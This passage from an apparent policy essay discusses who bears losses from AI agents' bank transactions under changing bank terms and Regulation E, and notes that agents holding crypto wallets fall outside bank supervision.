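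Banks are trying to settle who is liable for AI agents' transactions through their contracts. *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, reports that six major banks are changing their terms for customers who let outside AI tools into their accounts, and warns that customers may have to bear the losses themselves if an agent is hacked. The new terms may protect banks less than they hope, because a contract cannot make a consumer pay more for an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. The terms therefore help a bank only if the transfer counts as authorised. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by 7 December regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for agents were unfair.

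The banks have a reasonable case. They did not choose the agent, cannot test it and do not know what the customer told it to do. But most customers cannot test it either, and the bank can see things the customer can't, such as whether the receiving account opened yesterday and has already taken money from forty strangers. A fair rule would probably assign each loss to whoever could have prevented it most easily. That would often be the agent's provider if the agent misread a bill, the bank if it ignored an obviously suspicious recipient, and the customer if they removed a spending limit. If customers were refunded first and the bank and the provider divided the cost afterwards, customers would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model.

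The outcome also affects what supervisors can learn, because the bank records a loss only if it has to pay. A change in contract terms could therefore make agents look safer without preventing any wrong payments.

### Agents outside any supervised firm

The OCC supervises banks, so it does not oversee an agent that uses only a cryptocurrency wallet. Lobstar Wilde, for example, held its tokens in such a wallet, from which anyone with the private key, a secret code, can send money. No bank had to approve the transfer, and none could have reversed it.

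There is then nobody to apply most of the banking framework. No second line challenges the agent's limits, no auditor tests them, and nobody has to record losses or hold capital against them. The person who set up the agent can copy some of the controls but doesn't have to. For example, they could use a wallet that requires a second signature for any transfer above $1,000.

Gong points out that a person or an institution remains the legal principal, so victims have somebody to sue if they can find the principal and it has any money. Supervisors are more likely to encounter such an agent when it deals with a regulated firm, for instance when it sells tokens for dollars through an exchange or sends money to a bank account. The exchange or bank can check its customer's identity and block suspicious transfers. An agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it on services from other agents could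 go a long time without using either.
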